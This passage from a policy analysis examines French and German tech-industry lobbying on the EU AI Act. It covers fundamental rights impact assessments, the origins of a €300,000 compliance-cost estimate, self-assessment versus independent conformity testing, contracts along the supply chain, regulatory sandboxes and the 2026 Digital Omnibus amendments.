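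The exemption has hardly been tested. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. The same amendments postponed the duties for systems on the list to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026).

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

In early 2023, MEPs were also discussing a new requirement for deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. Deployers would have to work out whom the system would affect and how it might harm those people's rights.

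Bitkom and Numeum opposed a further assessment in the second point of their March letter, arguing that the original proposal was already thorough enough. Article 9 required providers to manage risks and Article 10 set standards for their data, and the associations thought these rules already covered potential harm to fundamental rights. They also pointed to Article 28, on users that change a system's purpose, and to the duty of other users to act if they noticed a risk. They warned that another assessment would mean "doubling requirements".

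Suppose, however, that a town council buys the ranking tool to recruit cooks for its school canteens. The publisher tested it mainly on applications for office jobs, where it is reasonable to reward good writing. The tool ranks fluent writers first and drops experienced cooks who write poor French. If the publisher sold it as a tool for ranking job applicants, the council has not changed its purpose and does not become a provider. The council's duty to act on a risk is of little use until someone notices the problem, and the rejected cooks don't know why they were rejected.

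The publisher could have tested the tool on more kinds of job, or limited its purpose to office work. But it cannot know every buyer's applicants and working conditions. Gattolin and colleagues wrote that risks to fundamental rights can come from the conditions of use as well as from design. Bitkom and Numeum based their own case against rules for general-purpose AI on a similar point. If risk depends on the use, the deployer is often in the best position to assess it.

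AlgorithmWatch and the other organisations wanted every deployer, public or private, to involve affected people in an assessment and publish it before each deployment. The associations' warning about duplication is more persuasive against this version. A retailer introducing the same tool in 200 shops might have to write 200 nearly identical assessments, and data protection law already requires an impact assessment for many such uses.

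Article 27 of the final Act is much narrower. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm might follow and what they will do if it occurs. The duty covers the first use, and in similar cases a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. If a data protection assessment already answers some of the questions, the deployer only has to answer the rest. The deployer must send the results to the national authority but does not have to consult the people affected.

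The town council would therefore have to consider who applies for canteen jobs before using the ranking tool. A restaurant chain that used the same tool to hire cooks would have no such duty, although the applicants it wrongly rejected would lose the same chance of a job.

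## Compliance costs, conformity assessment and regulatory sandboxes

A provider of a high-risk system has to pay for documentation, testing and staff before it can sell the system. In its December 2022 joint statement with DIGITALEUROPE, Numeum warned that a company with 50 employees could pay "well over €300,000" to put one AI-enabled product on the market. Numeum repeated the figure in its own summary four days later.

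### The €300,000 estimate

A footnote in the joint statement cites page 153 of the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the think tank CEPS and two partner firms carried out in late 2020. The estimate on that page is €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year.

Most of the underlying numbers come from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health-software expert at Philips. Cobbaert described what a company with 100 employees would pay to launch a medical device. Of the 11 people who answered a survey on these estimates at a workshop, six thought them the most realistic. The researchers then adapted them to smaller companies by dividing the costs into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of staff:

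total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)

At the lower end, fixed costs are €167,100 and variable costs €97,300, so a company with 50 employees pays €167,100 + €48,650 = €215,750. At the upper end the sum is €235,625 + €82,913 = €318,538. Applying the formula to each item gives the following breakdown:

| Item | Cost for 50 employees | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a quality management system | €60,100–120,100 | Once |
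| Training staff to use it | €800 | Once |
| Documenting it | €2,400 | Once |
| Outside audit of it | €24,400–48,800 | Once |
| Setting up an information security system | €22,500 | Once |
| Outside audit of the security system | €24,400 | Once |
| Technical documentation for the product | €7,500–22,500 | Once per product |
| Outside review of that documentation | €2,300–5,600 | Once per product |
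| Follow-up audit | €9,000 | Every year |
| One full-time employee to oversee compliance | €62,400 | Every year |

A quality management system is a company's set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The calculation is for a company that does not already have one. About €144,000 to €247,000 of the total is a one-off cost, and €71,400 recurs every year.

For a company that already has a quality system, the estimate falls to between €159,000 and €202,000. This may still be too high, because it includes €62,400 for an employee, although the study states elsewhere that companies with a quality system already do that employee's work as normal practice. Without that item, the range is about €97,000 to €140,000.

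CEPS had explained how to read these numbers more than a year before the joint statement. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, had claimed in 2021 that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) replied that this figure probably combined the upper estimate for a 100-employee company, €330,000, with a year's running costs. It stressed that a company pays the full amount only if it has no quality system, that further products cost less, and that only providers of high-risk systems need a quality system. The MEP Axel Voss nevertheless used €400,000 as a minimum, and calculated that it would cut an average SME's profits by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10% (Voss, 2022).

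The dispute over compliance costs is largely about how many companies would have to set up a quality system from scratch. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out of the official impact assessment because they thought most companies making AI already had such a system, so including it would be "misleading". That assumption is plausible for a manufacturer of medical scanners, but much less so for a start-up that sells recruitment software and has never had to certify a product.

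The estimate also includes about €60,000 to €88,000 for outside audits and reviews, most of which a typical provider of a system listed in Annex III does not need. But it leaves out the cost of delays in reaching the market, and it values work at €32 an hour, which most experts at the researchers' workshop thought too low for AI specialists. The researchers estimated separately that meeting the requirements themselves would cost up to €29,277 a year for a system worth €170,000, less the cost of anything the company already does.

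The study therefore supports a claim that a 50-employee company with no quality system could pay up to €319,000 in the first year for a high-risk product. It does not support "well over €300,000", because €300,000 is already near the top of the range, and its estimate does not apply to every "AI-enabled product". The Irish government's *AI Act - SME Test* reports that the Commission's own test found most SMEs would be unaffected, because only high-risk uses carry these duties.

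Numeum was still right that compliance could be expensive for the companies affected. At the wage used in the study, 50 full-time employees cost about €3.1 million a year, so the estimated first-year cost is 7% to 10% of their payroll.

No published measurement of the actual costs seems to exist. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small digital firms, asked for a study of actual impacts in *The AI Act: help or hindrance for SMEs?*. The closest evidence so far comes from 15 interviews and a workshop held in autumn 2025. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) found that small companies had more trouble than large ones and that some companies avoided high-risk products. One founder said that a start-up making high-risk devices had to hire a regulatory officer "from day one". These reports describe what companies expect and are already doing,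 but they do not show what compliance costs. The duties for systems on the list do not apply yet, so companies are still preparing.

### Conformity assessment

Much of this money pays for the conformity assessment and the preparation for it. For the publisher of a tool that ranks job applicants, the procedure in the 2024 Act works as follows:

1. The publisher confirms that the tool is on the Annex III list and that no exemption applies.
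2. It sets up a quality management system and builds the tool to meet the requirements. It has to manage risks, check the training data, keep automatic logs, test accuracy and security, and make sure that a recruiter can override the ranking.
3. It writes technical documentation that explains how the tool works and gives the test results.
4. It checks its own quality system, the documentation, and whether it really developed the tool in the way the documentation describes.
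5. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking that products need for sale in the EU, and registers the tool in a public database.
6. After sale it monitors the tool and reports serious incidents. If it changes the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

The publisher can simplify much of this by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a system complies with them, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

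No outside body takes part in these steps, and the same is true for every area of Annex III except biometrics. Providers of biometric systems need an outside check unless they fully apply harmonised standards or official specifications. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which often involves an outside body.

In June 2020, Syntec Numérique asked that companies assess their own systems before sale wherever no product law already required an assessment, with later checks "when problems are identified". The Commission's 2021 proposal came close to this by adopting self-assessment for most listed uses, so Numeum did not have to win this point in the negotiations.

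Three days after Syntec Numérique made its case, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) argued the opposite in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*. The researchers, from Cambridge and two other universities, wrote that "self-assessment cannot ensure that AI is trustworthy". They wanted independent centres to test high-risk systems before sale, and authorities to check them again afterwards because updates change the software. They argued that since bridges must meet strict requirements, it makes little sense to ask less of self-driving cars.

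The main weakness of self-assessment is that the publisher chooses the tests. Suppose a publisher tests its ranking tool on 5,000 applications to its existing customers, nearly all of them banks, and finds no difference between the ratings of men and women. An independent tester might add applications for warehouse jobs and find that the tool gives lower ratings to people who have taken parental leave. Later checks could also find this, but only after employers had rejected some of those applicants.

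Independent testing would not necessarily be expensive. The European Commission's study estimated outside fees of €18,200 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, based on about 50 hours of work. Finding someone to do the testing was the greater difficulty. Experts told the researchers that there were no common procedures for testing AI, and that the bodies certifying medical devices generally did not offer such tests for software, partly because they lacked the expertise. Requiring independent tests for every listed system in 2021 might have caused long queues. That risk is a good reason to introduce independent testing gradually, but a weaker reason to leave most uses permanently to self-assessment.

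### Duties along the supply chain

In both the 2022 statement and the October 2023 letter, Numeum asked that companies be free to divide responsibilities by contract. Bitkom and Numeum wanted the duties to go to whichever company was best placed to fulfil them, and accepted that contracts had to comply with the Act.

The request to assign tests by contract makes sense when several companies build a product together. An IT services firm might install a publisher's ranking tool for a supermarket chain, connect it to the chain's personnel records and train the recruiters. The publisher knows the model and the services firm knows the records, so a contract can assign each test to the company with the right information more precisely than a general law can.

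The objection is that the parties to a contract are often unequal. A software company with 12 employees that builds on a large supplier's model usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. If those terms make the customer responsible for all testing and all fines, the small company takes on risks it cannot investigate. There are already signs of this problem. Companies told Hacker and colleagues that original model providers tended to distance themselves from liability once a customer had modified the model, and that customers often lacked the technical information they needed.

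Article 25 of the final Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system becomes the provider, although the two can allocate the obligations differently by contract. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system.

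A services firm and a publisher can agree on who does the work and who pays if something goes wrong, but in general a provider cannot use a contract to escape its duties towards the authorities. The final Act gives a small company a right to information from its supplier but little protection against harsh contract terms. Parliament's 2023 position would have made unfair terms imposed on an SME or start-up non-binding. That rule would have helped many of Numeum's smaller members, but the final Act does not include it.

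### Overlapping laws and national authorities

Numeum's other request about duties concerned products already covered by safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. The signatories of the 2022 statement feared that manufacturers would have to go through similar procedures twice. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues* (2023) also warned that, under the proposal, the outside bodies that already certified these products might need a new authorisation for AI, although some sectors were already short of such bodies.

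Software that looks for tumours in scans, for example, usually needs an outside check under medical-device law, and its manufacturer must already manage risks and keep a technical file. The AI Act adds requirements on training data, logs and human oversight. Some of this work overlaps, but a device can pass a conventional safety check and still miss more tumours in patients from groups that were rare in its training data.

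The legislators met much of the demand on procedure. A manufacturer can keep one technical file and go through one conformity assessment, in which the body that checks the device also checks that it meets the AI requirements. The European Commission's study suggests that this saves a modest amount, with the AI assessment estimated to cost €16,800 within an existing product check and €23,000 in a separate one.

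The requirements themselves still overlap, and later evidence supports Numeum's concern. Hacker and colleagues concluded that companies struggled most with the combination of EU laws, rather than with the AI Act alone. The online bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment overlapped with German rules on risk management in banks. That is one company's estimate, and the remaining 10% may include the parts that matter most to loan applicants rejected by an algorithm.

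Numeum also wanted national authorities to apply the Act in the same way. In 2022 it asked for one central contact point in each member state and strong coordination by the AI Board, which brings together government representatives. In October 2023 Bitkom and Numeum asked governments not to adopt local rules and called for early preparation with the companies concerned. The final Act includes both the contact points and the board. But each country still has its own authorities, and several governments were late in setting them up.

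### Regulatory sandboxes

The signatories of the 2022 statement asked for two kinds of sandbox. In a "pre-regulation" sandbox, companies try out a draft law so that legislators can see its effects. For example, the publisher of the ranking tool might write the documentation the draft required and record how long it took. If the work took 400 hours instead of an expected 40, legislators could still change the draft article. A "post-regulation" sandbox, the usual kind, helps companies comply with an existing law.

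The joint statement called on member states to set up sandboxes "notably at a pan-European level". Numeum left these words out of its summary and asked only that member states set up sandboxes. It may have cut them only for brevity, since it kept the request for strong European coordination.

In 2020, Syntec Numérique had proposed more generous terms, under which companies in a sandbox would have lighter data-protection duties and could test products without risking penalties. It argued that citizens would benefit too, because companies would learn to comply while they innovated. But the people whose data a company uses in a test have the same interest in privacy as anyone else, and they may not know about the test.

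The final Act grants most of the protection from penalties but little of the relief from data-protection duties. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. If a company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it does not face administrative fines for breaking the Act. The same applies to data-protection law if the data-protection authority took part and gave guidance. The company remains liable for damage it causes to others. Under Article 58, SMEs normally take part free of charge.

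Article 59 allows companies to reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop AI for certain public interests, such as health, the environment and safe transport. The company must show that anonymous data would not be enough, keep the personal data in a separate and protected environment, and delete it afterwards. A hospital partner developing a cancer test might qualify, but the publisher of the ranking tool would have to follow the ordinary data-protection rules.

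A company leaves the sandbox with a report that authorities must take into account favourably. The company still has to complete the conformity assessment, so the sandbox reduces uncertainty more than it reduces work. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also lists learning for future changes to the law as one of the aims. This keeps part of the idea behind the pre-regulation sandbox, although the learning now comes after the law.

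DIGITALEUROPE tested the draft itself rather than wait for governments to do so. The federation had mentioned the exercise in the 2022 statement, and published the results in *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023). The research firm Savanta interviewed representatives of nine start-ups and SMEs, mostly chief executives, between 2 March and 20 April 2023. DIGITALEUROPE chose the companies from past nominees for its Future Unicorn Award. They included the German model developer Aleph Alpha, the British chip designer Graphcore and the Estonian identity-checking company Veriff, but no French companies.

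About two-thirds of the participants had only a basic knowledge of the proposal. Several did not know which risk category their products belonged to. Around half expected to need 6 to 12 months to comply once the rules and standards were final, and others expected it to take longer. Those who thought their products were low-risk had few worries, while those who expected theirs to be high-risk feared substantial costs and losing investors. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said that investors were pushing the company to focus on the United States first. Many participants also saw advantages, including a better reputation and one set of rules instead of 27.

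Despite its name, the exercise consisted of interviews, with no supervised testing of products. DIGITALEUROPE acknowledged that the figures were "indicative only". A federation that opposed parts of the bill had chosen the participants, which could have affected the answers. All the participants expected higher costs, but DIGITALEUROPE concluded that nobody could yet calculate how much higher, although six months earlier it and Numeum had been warning of costs well over €300,000.

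### The 2026 amendments

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these rules before most of the high-risk duties applied. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The largest change postpones the duties for listed systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the new high-risk deadlines run into 2028. The 2028 deadline applies to AI in regulated products, for which the European Parliament had proposed 2 August 2028, four years after the Act entered into force. DIGITALEUROPE had requested the same transition period in October 2023.

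The official reason for the delay supports an early warning from industry. In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements (UE) 2024/1689* (2026), the legislators acknowledged that harmonised standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

There were also reasons not to delay. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, recommended that the EU not slow down the regulation of high-risk AI. A recruitment company's head of research had told Hacker and colleagues that firms that took the law seriously were at a disadvantage, because others ignored it while nobody enforced it. The delay prolongs that disadvantage and makes job applicants wait longer for the Act's protection.

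The other changes mostly reduce the burden on companies:

- **Small firms:** some of the relief for SMEs now extends to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME limits but are not yet large. All providers and deployers have a softer duty to train staff in AI, which requires them to support their employees' knowledge rather than guarantee it.
- **Overlaps:** the Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements for products whose own safety law gives equivalent protection. The regulation also amends the EU's machinery law, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes.
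- **Sandboxes:** the regulation introduces new ones, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had included a sandbox at EU level, an idea close to the "pan-European" scheme of the 2022 statement.

The rule on overlaps comes closest to Numeum's earlier demands. It could spare the manufacturer of the tumour software some duplicate work, but only where the Commission finds that medical-device law protects patients equally well.

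In its comment on the wider digital omnibus package, Numeum welcomed sandboxes as a place to test products with regulators "without regulatory paralysis". But it was unsure how the Act would fit with the rules for health, industry and machinery, and when the strictest duties would apply. It wanted the Act to work with these older laws, "not above them".
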